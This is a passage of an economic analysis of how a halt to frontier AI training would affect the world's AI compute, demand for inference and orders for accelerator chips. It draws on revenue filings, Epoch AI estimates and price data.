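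An older forecast does split Anthropic's compute spending between training and inference. *半年亏损超800亿美元，Anthropic的钱被谁赚走了？* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites press accounts of Anthropic's internal projections from the start of the year. They put training at more than $12 billion in 2026 and inference for paying users at nearly $7 billion, rising to $23 billion and $16 billion in 2027. R&D would therefore have taken most of the spending in both years, about 63% and then 59%. The forecast is weak evidence for the split, though, because its total was much too low. Anthropic had spent almost all of the projected $19 billion by the end of September, and its revenue had grown 13-fold in a year while its compute bill grew a little over fourfold.

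The revenue figures do at least narrow the possibilities. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra's numbers for the third quarter work out at 58 cents. In 2025, with a gross margin of 40%, serving customers alone had cost 60 cents per dollar. At that rate the third-quarter bill for serving would have been $10.2 billion, which is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute, so serving must have become cheaper relative to revenue. How much cheaper makes all the difference:

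| Cost of serving, per dollar of revenue | Serving customers, share of third-quarter compute | Left for R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | 69% | 31% |
| 30 cents | 52% | 48% |
| 20 cents | 34% | 66% |

Anthropic used about 7% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025, so even this wide range changes the world total by less than three percentage points. But the other developers' R&D shares may be just as uncertain, and if they all moved in the same direction, the world total could be anywhere from 15% to 30%.

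In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) want the US securities regulator to ask Anthropic for more information, including how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft and how much it earns through each. More than 40% of its revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces. Such gaps in disclosure have already caused errors in estimates. Epoch AI inferred from press reports that these marketplaces brought in 20% to 25% of Anthropic's model revenue in 2025. According to filing documents that 刘 describes, Amazon's and Google's alone brought in 47%, and Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports nearly 50% for the first half of 2026 with Microsoft included. Epoch's total compute estimate still stands because Anthropic pays for the chips behind those sales, but an error of a factor of two in the revenue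 share is a reason to treat the other estimates with caution.

OpenAI's accounts don't show how much of its compute bill was for research either. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an audited OpenAI statement for 2025 that reached the press, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, so a compute bill of about $16 billion is plausible.

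The developers' share of world compute has probably gone up. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year, so spending at both Anthropic and OpenAI has grown faster than the industry's. In May, Epoch AI expected each company's capacity to grow about fourfold over 2026, because newer chips do more per dollar. If that happened, while the world total grew between 2.6-fold and threefold and the other three developers kept pace with it, the five would have 44% to 48% of world compute at the end of 2026. On those assumptions, the reference case's 45% is somewhat high for 2025 but about right for today. The absolute numbers are much larger now, and 22% of the present fleet would be 9 to 11 million H100-equivalents.

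The longer the leading AI companies outgrow everyone else, the larger the share of compute a halt would free. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple illustration in which two leading companies start with a fifth of world compute and increase their share by a third each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If half of their compute still went to R&D at that point, a research halt would free about 40% of the world's AI compute from those two companies alone. If that trend held, demand from the rest of the economy would be more likely to keep chipmakers busy through a halt in 2027 than through one in 2031.

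### Who uses the rest

More than half of the world's AI compute was used for other work at the end of 2025, and nobody has a full breakdown of it. A large part went to recommender systems, which earn their owners money and have nothing to do with the frontier. If Meta still gave them half of its chips, they occupied around a million H100-equivalents at Meta alone. Google also runs them for search, video and advertising.

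Cloud customers use another share of AI compute. They include smaller chatbot developers and companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download and operate on rented hardware. Epoch AI thinks demand for these models may be surging because the better ones are not far behind the frontier in quality. Other customers generate video and audio, or use AI in biology and robotics. Some of the chips in this group serve frontier models. Microsoft's own products that run on OpenAI's models, for example, may need up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's entire fleet.

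A research halt would leave all of this alone. The low-threshold halt, in the version that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted, would not.

| Work outside the frontier developers | Running existing models | Training under the low-threshold halt |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | Legal | Stopped above the limits, unless regulators exempt it |
| Smaller chatbot developers | Legal | Stopped for most competitive new models |
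| Open-weight models | Legal | Stopped for large new releases; small fine-tuning stays legal |
| Video and image generation | Legal | Stopped for the largest models |
| Biology, robotics and other science | Legal | Small runs stay legal; exemptions possible for larger ones |

Some video models may reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for any new model. Epoch AI estimates that Sora Turbo, a video generator that OpenAI released in 2024, took between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP to train.

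Recommenders could be the difficult case, because tastes and posts change and companies have reason to keep training these models on fresh data. The draft limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP, which by its own arithmetic 1,000 H100s would use in a little over a day. Regulators would have to either exempt recommenders or accept that every large feed and advertising system would slowly get worse. It is unclear whether they would exempt advertising as readily as medicine.

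### Why published inference shares disagree

Several firms publish a figure for the share of AI compute that goes to inference. The figures differ, mostly because the firms are measuring different things.

| Source | What it measures | Inference share, 2025 (estimate) | Inference share, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurum Group | Spending on managed AI platform services | 59% | 72% |
| McKinsey | Power demand of AI data centers | 47% | 60% |
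| Epoch AI | Compute at OpenAI only | About 50% | None |
| Epoch AI | Compute spending at Anthropic only | 40% | None |

Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) covers services that customers buy ready-made from a provider. In 2025, customers spent $23.1 billion on managed inference and $16.3 billion on managed training. Those sums are small relative to the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone had cloud bills of about $23 billion that year. A company that trains on chips it runs itself, as Google and Meta do, would not normally count as a buyer of managed training. Inference's 59% share of the combined spending is therefore much better evidence of what ordinary businesses buy than of how the world's accelerators are used.

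McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* draws on a December 2025 model of data-center demand. The model estimates 20.9 gigawatts for AI inference and 23.1 for AI training in 2025, and projects 93.3 and 62.2 in 2030. It covers far more of the industry, but its 2025 total of 44 gigawatts is puzzling. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI found for OpenAI, the world's 16 million operating H100-equivalents would draw about 18 gigawatts. Cooling and older, less efficient chips would account for part of the difference. The rest suggests that McKinsey counts a good deal of equipment as AI that Epoch AI does not.

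Two other firms that journalists often quote, TrendForce and Deloitte, use different measures. TrendForce counts servers shipped, but a buyer can later switch a server between training and inference. Deloitte looks at computation. Training usually keeps a chip busier than inference does, so a fleet split evenly between the two will do more than half of its computation in training. Nvidia's estimate that inference brought in about 40% of its data-center revenue dates from early 2024, before reasoning models and coding agents, so it is too old to use for the current share.

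None of these measures captures exactly how much compute a halt would free. A high inference share can include a lot of research, since synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning run largely on inference that a research halt would stop. External inference would continue, but only the developers know how much of it they do.

The world totals help estimate how much compute the low-threshold halt would free, which the developers' own figures cannot show. Training made up a little over half of AI power demand in 2025, according to McKinsey's numbers. If its share of accelerator use were the same, and frontier R&D accounted for 22 percentage points of that, training by everyone else would account for about 30. A halt that stopped both would free roughly half the world's AI compute, and the premise that most compute is untouched would be about as likely to be false as true. Exemptions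 and small legal runs would reduce the amount freed, perhaps by a lot if regulators spared recommender systems.

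## Whether demand for inference would keep growing without new frontier models

A halt to frontier training would leave most of the world's AI compute running, but chipmakers need the workload to grow. If customers used the same amount of inference every year, inference providers would buy new accelerators only to replace old ones. The second premise is that use would keep growing even if the best models stayed the same.

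*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. But developers released new models every few months throughout this period, so these figures can't directly show how much revenue would have grown without those releases.

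### Four factors

The amount of computing that inference takes is a product of four things:

inference computation = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × computation per token

A task here is one job, such as answering a question or fixing a bug, and its tokens include those the model reads and writes. Because the factors multiply, moderate growth in each can produce large growth in the total. If the number of users grew by 20% in a year, tasks per user grew by 50%, and tokens per task doubled, total tokens would rise 3.6-fold. If computation per token halved in the same year, total computation would rise only 1.8-fold.

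| Factor | What could change it during a halt | Dependence on new frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People and firms that have yet to adopt AI | Low for the first few years |
| Tasks per user | Better software around the models, habit, lower prices | High for new kinds of work, lower for more of the same work |
| Tokens per task | Agents in place of chat, longer reasoning | Moderate, since agents have to be reliable enough to trust |
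| Computation per token | Better serving software, smaller models | Low, and the change is mostly downwards |

The number of users has the least room to grow. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, so the total cannot rise tenfold again. Most do not pay; OpenAI had just over 100 million paying users at the end of September, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Any large increase in computing would have to come from people and firms giving models more tasks or longer ones.

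### Whether the world is short of tokens

The most careful comparison of supply and demand is Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). It estimates how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce and compares that with several rough measures of demand.

For supply, it assumes that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of world capacity, run Kimi K2.6, then the strongest open model. A chip first reads the input all at once (prefill) and then writes the output token by token (decode). Prefill is limited mainly by how fast the chip calculates, and decode by how fast it can move data from memory. Software can overlap the two phases, so the slower resource sets the pace:

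time per batch = the larger of (total calculating time) and (total data-moving time)

When a rack of 72 GB200s serves B users at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, calculation takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds and moving data takes about 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. These times are equal at around 870 users, and adding users beyond that doesn't raise the rack's output. Its theoretical peak is more than 600,000 output tokens per second. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs and found that real chips reach about 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, which lowers the peak to 400,000. There were about 48,000 racks of the two types, so their total is close to 20 billion output tokens per second.

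Longer inputs lower it sharply:

| Kind of request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Supply at the end of 2025 (output tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| Typical coding agent | 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| Long agent session | 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI expects this supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size.

Demand is much harder to measure. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, of which perhaps 130 million were output. The research firm Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed about 5 billion per second, also counting input. Both totals had been growing roughly tenfold a year.

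Epoch AI also estimated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 47% of 30 million, used it as heavily as staff at the companies keenest on AI. Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens a day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At those rates, the engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

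For general requests, supply was five times even the highest demand estimate, and only long agent sessions would have caused a shortage, so these numbers do not show that the world had run out of chips by the end of 2025. The 4 billion figure is also hypothetical, since few employers allow anything like $300 a day. Rising prices are stronger evidence of scarcity. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026, and Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak hours.

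Even during a boom, inference computation grew far more slowly than the tenfold annual growth in tokens suggests. Computing capacity grew only about threefold a year, so the average computation needed per token must have fallen by roughly a factor of three each year, or by less if companies also moved chips from training to inference or kept them busier.

### What existing models could still be used for

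You and Bye think that if model progress stopped, revenue "would almost certainly continue to grow for a while" as more people adopted existing AI. They expect that even if progress froze in August 2027, after the two companies' combined revenue had passed $300 billion a year, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. That would mean a little over threefold growth without better models. This is their judgement, and they give no timetable for it.

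Many customers do not use the best models available. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage on Microsoft Azure and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models. When they ranked tokens by the intelligence of the model that handled them, even those at the 90th percentile went to models well below the best available. Programmers mostly chose models near the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much weaker ones. Customers on weaker models could increase their usage, or move to better models, for some time before a halt in frontier training held them back.

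Agents could increase demand for computing more than new users would. Epoch AI estimates that a request with 128,000 input tokens takes 40 times as much chip capacity as one with 8,000, because the model has to process more tokens and compare each one with more of the others. A firm that moved its staff from short chats to long agent sessions could therefore multiply its chip use without new models or more employees. The increase would be smaller than 40-fold, since an agent rereads much of the same text at every step and software can store the earlier results. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes customers already making this shift by deploying more agents to complete more steps. Longer reasoning would also increase chip use, until the extra reasoning stopped improving the answers.

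Software and smaller models would also improve without new frontier models. The investment firm Activant reports that Fireworks, which runs open models for others, processes 25 trillion tokens a day, 95% of them with fine-tuned models (Vickery and Sarracino, 2026, *Inference is Accelerating*). One customer, the note-taking company Notion, cut its response time from two seconds to about a third of a second by fine-tuning. Of the three halts, only the low-threshold one would hold this business back.

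A new model can enlarge the market without being at the frontier. Using OpenRouter data, Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mostly drew usage from older Sonnets, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained users without any immediate loss to other models. Gemini Flash 2.0 is an economy model that costs $0.10 per million input tokens. However, OpenRouter covers only a small share of the industry. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that it handles just under 1% of the market, and Vickery and Sarracino put it at 5% to 10% of tokens.

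### How much growth came from new models

The timing of past growth is the best reason to doubt that demand would keep growing without new frontier models. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, then threefold in 2024. Growth sped up again when coding agents became good enough for serious work, which You and Bye date to Anthropic's release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the following quarter. On this view, the industry grows in a series of S-curves that each start with a new ability and level off as everyone who wants it gets it, and a halt to frontier training would make the current curve the last for a while.

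*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that use of a new model on OpenRouter rises sharply and then levels off within weeks. This probably understates how long use of a frozen model could keep growing, because developers on a marketplace can switch models in minutes, while a bank or hospital may take a year to start using one.

Buyers have also used falling prices to move to better models. The price of matching the best models of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold, according to Demirer and colleagues, yet the average price that customers pay per token has hardly moved. The intelligence score of the median token rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year, according to the study's later journal version, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. During a halt, customers already on the best model would have nothing to upgrade to, so they would have to use it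 for more work or spend less.

Some companies were already spending less on AI. Uber used up its full-year budget for AI coding by April 2026 and then capped each engineer at $1,500 a month per tool, Vickery and Sarracino report, and Microsoft cancelled most of its internal licences for Anthropic's coding agent. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described other companies looking for cheaper models in June. Under a spending cap, use can still grow when prices fall, so a cap hurts chip demand less than it hurts model developers' revenue.

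Prices would probably fall faster in a halt, because frozen models would become harder to tell apart. Vickery and Sarracino estimate that open models trail the leading closed ones by about six months, so those that stayed legal could soon catch up once the frontier stopped moving. Customers have so far been slow to treat them as substitutes. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of equal measured intelligence, but their share of tokens in Demirer and colleagues' data stays below 30%, evidently because firms also pay for trust and reliability. Even so, OpenAI cut prices on two recent models after corporate customers moved work to cheaper Chinese ones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

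A move to smaller models would reduce chip demand more than a price war among large models would. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models.

Better serving software has the same effect. One widely used program, vLLM, manages a chip's memory in small blocks to waste less of it, and produces two to four times as many tokens from the same hardware. Another, SGLang, avoids processing the same opening text twice and has reached up to 6.4 times the output on suitable work. Many companies already use these programs and will not get the same gains again. But engineers would have years to optimise models that had stopped changing, and AI now helps write the code that runs on the chips.

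### What lower prices do to demand

Whether cheaper tokens mean fewer chips depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. For larger price changes, a common simplification is:

new tokens = old tokens × (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity

Suppose better software cuts the computation per token to a tenth, and the price falls by the same proportion. Total computation is then the new number of tokens divided by ten:

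| Elasticity | Tokens used | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as many | 0.63 times as much |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as many | 1.26 times as much |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

Greater efficiency increases the total use of chips if the elasticity of demand is above one, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox, but leaves chips idle if it is below one.

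Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one, based on how usage responded when one of several companies selling access to the same model changed its price. Some of that response must be customers switching sellers, so the market-wide elasticity is probably lower. The researchers see little room for a Jevons effect in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, also calls demand inelastic overall, although making some models very cheap led people to use them for far more tasks.

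Day-to-day data cannot capture the products that companies build a year after a price cut, so the long-run elasticity should be higher, though how much higher is unknown. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) traces a 600-fold fall in the price of input tokens, from $60 per million for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for an economy model of similar or better quality in early 2026. Use grew dramatically over those years, but the models also improved greatly, so it is hard to separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of better models.

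The price of tokens can also fall because chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins, neither of which reduces the computation per token. If competition between identical models halved the price, an elasticity of 1.1 would imply 2.1 times as many tokens and as much computing. Interchangeable models could therefore reduce developers' profits while increasing demand for chips, at least until the developers ran short of money to rent them.

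### Natural experiments

No government has ever frozen the frontier, but individual companies have gone through periods when their models fell behind or disappeared.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, from 144% in the second, which looks at first like a sign of weakening demand for inference. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion according to early reports and $17 billion in the amended filing described in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, calculated that monthly revenue barely rose between July and September. Figures cited by You and Bye fit this calculation. The reported run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, or $5.4 billion a month, and the whole quarter averaged only $5.7 billion a month.

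Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to competitors' models. Users disliked several versions of Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and there may have been a summer lull. Price cuts also reduced revenue by about $600 million. At the old prices, revenue would have grown about 52%.

OpenAI had the opposite experience in the same months. Its revenue rose almost 50% to $10 billion, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits demand for its newer models and business products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also mentions aggressive price cuts. Together the two companies went from $18.3 billion to $27 billion, a rise of about 48% in one quarter. (The sum is rough, because Anthropic counts all sales through cloud companies as revenue and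 OpenAI counts only its own share of some.)

Anthropic's slow summer is weak evidence of what a halt in frontier training would do to demand. Its customers could switch to a rival's better model, but in a halt no rival would have a better model to offer. That summer therefore probably overstates how badly a halt would hurt an individual developer. It also understates the risk to the whole industry, because rivals' new models kept total demand growing.

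OpenAI's autumn revenue is slightly better evidence. Its revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its own target, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The reports partly blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but that model came out only in mid-November, so it cannot explain a flat October. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) adds that, according to insiders, customers have not increased their spending. Demand may be levelling off, as at the top of an S-curve. Customers may equally be moving to Anthropic or Google, or lower prices may be hiding a rise in use, and two months is too short a time to tell.

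The closest thing to a direct test began on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The models were unavailable for about a fifth of the second quarter, yet Anthropic's revenue for that quarter more than doubled. Its operating profit was $974 million, well above the $559 million company projection reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

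That is only weak evidence for the premise. Most of the quarter's growth may have come before June 12, and profit could have beaten the forecast because costs were low. Nineteen days is also less time than most firms need to cancel a project. Anthropic's most expensive models may also have contributed little to its sales. Willison (2026) reproduces July spending data from Ramp, which provides payment cards to 70,000 businesses, in which Fable 5 accounted for only 8% of spending on Anthropic's models.

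The same data show that some customers are slow to switch to newer models. Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 8.3% of the spending, compared with 3.6% for its successor, Sonnet 5. Customers spent four times as much on Opus 4.6 as on the newer Opus 4.7. Opus 5 accounted for only 3.5%, but Anthropic had released it a week before the month ended. OpenRouter's users switch much faster. The ten most popular models there in December 2025 had held 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. The spending by Ramp's customers suggests that many businesses would be content with a model that stopped improving, but none of these figures measures whether businesses that keep an old model use it more each year.

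### A plausible range

The evidence is good enough to rule out a sudden collapse in demand and too weak to support a single forecast. These three cases show what different assumptions imply for each year of a halt:

| Yearly change | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | × 1.1 | × 1.2 | × 1.3 |
| Tasks per user | × 1.3 | × 1.6 | × 2.0 |
| Tokens per task | × 1.4 | × 1.8 | × 2.3 |
| Computation per token | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
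| **Inference computation** | **× 1.0** | **× 1.7** | **× 3.0** |

Annual growth in demand for inference computation would therefore plausibly range from zero to a tripling, with about 70% as a middle estimate. These figures assume that the number of tokens grows twofold a year in the low case, about 3.5-fold in the middle case and sixfold in the high case, compared with tenfold recently. The size of that slowdown is a judgement based on how closely past spurts in token use followed new models and how much more use could be made of existing ones. The figures also assume that computation per token halves each year, a slower improvement than the recent threefold fall, because a halt would hold back research on efficient models as well as large ones.

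The assumption about computation per token matters as much as any of the others. If computation per token kept falling threefold a year, the middle case would drop to about 1.2, although cheaper tokens would increase use and offset part of the drop. If it fell by only 20%, the middle case would rise to about 2.8.

Growth would also slow as the halt went on. At 1.7 times a year, inference would triple in about two years. That is roughly all the further growth that You and Bye's trillion-dollar guess allows, if computing keeps pace with revenue. Growth in the first two years could easily match or beat the middle case, as firms learned to use agents they already had and the freed chips eased the present shortage. By the fourth or fifth year, growth near the low end looks more likely. Growth would be faster than this under a narrow halt, since developers could keep improving models below the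 limit, and slower under a low-threshold halt.

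## Why chip orders depend on how fast use grows

Chip orders depend much more on how fast AI use grows than on how much AI people use. Installed accelerators would keep working during a halt to frontier training, so buyers would need new ones only to handle additional work and to replace chips that wore out. Chipmakers could therefore lose most of their orders even if people used AI more every year.

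If a taxi company has 100 busy cars and its passenger numbers rise 20% in a year, it needs to buy 20 more cars. If growth slows to 10% the next year, it needs only 12 more for its fleet of 120. The car dealer's orders fall 40%, even though the company is carrying more passengers than ever.

Economists call this the acceleration principle. The name refers to changes in the speed of growth, not to accelerator chips. The American economist John Maurice Clark described it in 1917, using railway cars as an example. Railways bought new cars mainly when traffic was growing, so orders could collapse even if traffic growth only slowed.

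### A model of the fleet

Set the world's fleet of accelerators at 1 on the day a halt begins, and suppose that every chip is busy. The halt frees a share f, so the remaining work occupies 1 − f. Over the next year that work grows by a factor g, where g = 2 means that it doubles. Owners also retire a share r of the old fleet. They have to order the difference between what they need and what they still have:

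first-year orders = g × (1 − f) − 1 + r

If the result is negative, nobody needs a new chip and some of the old ones stand idle.

Without a halt, a fleet that tripled in a year, as the world's did in 2025, would need orders of 2.0, or two new units of capacity for each one already installed. The table compares a halt with that baseline, leaving out replacement for now. It uses the earlier estimates that a research halt would free about 22.5% of the fleet and a narrow halt about 2.5%. The 1.7 row is the middle estimate of how fast inference would grow with frontier models frozen.

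| Growth in remaining use (g) | Orders if nothing were freed | Orders in a narrow halt | Orders in a research halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 1.93 (4% lower) | 1.33 (34% lower) |
| 2.0 | 1.00 (50% lower) | 0.95 (53% lower) | 0.55 (73% lower) |
| 1.7 | 0.70 (65% lower) | 0.66 (67% lower) | 0.32 (84% lower) |
| 1.5 | 0.50 (75% lower) | 0.46 (77% lower) | 0.16 (92% lower) |
| 1.29 | 0.29 (85% lower) | 0.26 (87% lower) | 0 |

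Slower growth reduces chip orders more than freed capacity does. In the middle case of a research halt, orders drop from 2.0 to 0.32. Slower growth alone would have taken them to 0.70, which is about three quarters of the fall. If you subtract the freed chips first, slower growth accounts for 60%. A narrow halt frees almost no chips, but it would still cut orders by two thirds if growth slowed to 1.7.

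Freed capacity removes a larger share of orders when use grows slowly. At g = 1.7 it removes over half of the orders that slower growth had left, and at 1.29 it removes all of them. The estimate of f is uncertain. If a research halt freed 15% of the fleet, middle-case orders would be about 0.45, and if it freed 36%, they would be 0.09. A low-threshold halt might free half the fleet, in which case use would have to double before anyone needed new chips.

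Chips can be freed only once. Under a research halt, the remaining work would fill the spare capacity in about three months if it tripled each year, six months if it grew 70% a year, and 17 months if it grew 20% a year. After that, every further increase in use would need new hardware.

The model applies one growth rate to all the remaining work, including recommender systems and training by other companies, but the 1.7 covers only inference. If the other work grew more slowly, orders would be lower than the table shows.

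### Replacement and the second year

Replacing chips adds directly to orders. If owners replaced a tenth of the fleet each year, orders in the middle case would rise from 0.32 to 0.42.

A tenth is probably too high for the first years, because the fleet is so young. In a fleet that has tripled every year, two thirds of the capacity is less than a year old and less than 1% is between four and five years old. If chips last five years, owners would have to replace under 1% of the original fleet in the first year of a halt, 2% in the second, 7% in the third, 22% in the fourth and 67% in the fifth. Replacement would therefore bring chipmakers many orders only if the halt lasted several years.

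Nobody knows how long these chips will stay useful. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that large technology companies were overstating their profits by writing chips off too slowly. Rental prices have since supported the companies' position. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the H100, on sale since 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% from a month before. The article attributes the rise to firms renting old chips because they could not get newer ones. But if a halt in frontier training left chips to spare, an owner could let an old one fail without replacing it.

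In the middle case, again without replacement, the fleet is 1.32 and fully busy by the end of the first year. If use grows another 1.7-fold in the second year, the fleet must reach 2.24, so orders rise to 0.92, nearly three times the first year's. If use grows only 1.4-fold, orders still rise, to 0.53. They would fall below the first year's level only if use grew less than about 1.24-fold.

So a research halt could give chipmakers one very bad year followed by a partial recovery. Orders would recover towards a lower path because use would be growing from a base 22.5% smaller than chipmakers had planned for.

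### From chips to dollars

A fall against a tripling baseline can be steep and still leave chipmakers with as much revenue as they had the year before. If the fleet tripled in the last year before the halt, it grew from 0.33 to 1, and orders that year were 0.67. Set spending in that year at 100. Chips gain about 30% in capacity per dollar each year, so the same capacity then costs 1 ÷ 1.3 as much:

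spending = 100 × (orders ÷ 0.67) ÷ 1.3

| Growth in remaining use | Spending in a narrow halt | Spending in a research halt |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 222 | 153 |
| 2.0 | 110 | 63 |
| 1.7 | 76 | 37 |
| 1.5 | 53 | 19 |

For spending to hold at 100 under a narrow halt, use would have to grow about 1.9-fold, a little above the middle estimate. Under a research halt, it would have to grow about 2.4-fold, well into the optimistic part of the range of estimates.

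In the second year of the middle case, spending under a research halt would recover from 37 to 82 if use kept growing 1.7-fold, or to 47 if growth slowed to 1.4-fold. If use grew at a steady rate over a longer halt, orders for capacity would grow at the same rate, but the 30% gain would make each unit cost less every year. Spending would therefore rise from year to year only if use grew by more than 30% a year.

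The tripling baseline is somewhat high. To triple the fleet again, buyers would have to raise their spending 2.3-fold, but Epoch AI estimates that hyperscaler capex is growing about 70% a year. At that pace, with chips improving as before, orders would be about 1.5 times the existing fleet. The fleet would then grow 2.5-fold, close to the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI has measured more recently. Against this lower baseline, a research halt would cut orders by 78% in the middle case, compared with 84% in the table.

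### Chips already on the way

Buyers cannot react at once to a change in demand. Epoch AI estimates that a large purchase of GPUs takes about half a year from decision to use, a data center one to two years, and a new leading-edge chip factory four to five years. Accelerators ordered before a training halt would keep arriving for months after it.

That makes the slump in new orders deeper. A fleet on course to triple in a year grows by about 73% in six months. If all of those chips arrived, they would more than cover the 0.32 needed for the whole first year in the middle case, and at g = 1.7 the remaining work would take about 18 months to fill the fleet. Buyers would have to order again six months before then, so they could have almost no reason to place new orders for roughly a year. Revenue would fall less than orders at first, and non-cancellable contracts would delay its fall further.

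Epoch AI also expects investors to build in steps because the returns are uncertain. They spend, see what the products earn, and then decide whether to continue. A training halt would come partway through one of these steps, and buyers would probably reassess any spending they had not yet committed to.

### Rents would fall before orders did

The formula counts every freed chip as a lost order. That is too pessimistic in a shortage, because some customers want more computing than they can get, and the freed chips would go to them first. Part of the market is still short of chips in late 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys cloud companies and their customers about rental prices, compared trying to rent a cluster in the spring to buying drugs.

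Suppose a research halt put 22.5% of the fleet up for rent overnight. The remaining users would have to use 29% more computing to keep the fleet full. That would take a price cut of about 21% at a price elasticity of 1.1, or 27% at 0.8. If users took up the freed chips immediately, growth would start from a full fleet, and orders in the middle case would be 0.70, more than double the 0.32 in the table.

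Price cuts of that size would undo only part of the recent increases. Rents for Nvidia's B200 rose 48% between late August and late November, according to figures from the price tracker Ornn in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). A 27% cut would still leave rents slightly above their August level, at which hyperscalers were buying chips as fast as they ever had.

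This calculation has two problems. The elasticity estimates are based on token prices, but chip rent is only part of the cost of a token, so rents would have to fall further than token prices to produce the same increase in use. Use may also have become less responsive to price. Eric Glyman, co-chief executive of Ramp, said in November that businesses' extra use no longer made up for falling token prices. Token spending by the companies in Ramp's data rose 42% in July, then only 1.5% over August and September combined and 1.65% in October. Spending growth picked up in mid-November, when spending was up 12% on a month earlier and use was up 27%. Glyman's explanation for the weak months was that much office work does not need a smarter model, so once a model is good enough, a lower price brings in little new work.

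One small case broadly fits the theory that freed chips return to the market at a discount. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on SpaceX's cluster of about 50,000 H200s, a slightly improved H100. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reports that SpaceX began looking for other tenants and cut rents on small clusters of newer chips by up to 35%. SpaceX offered the H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate.

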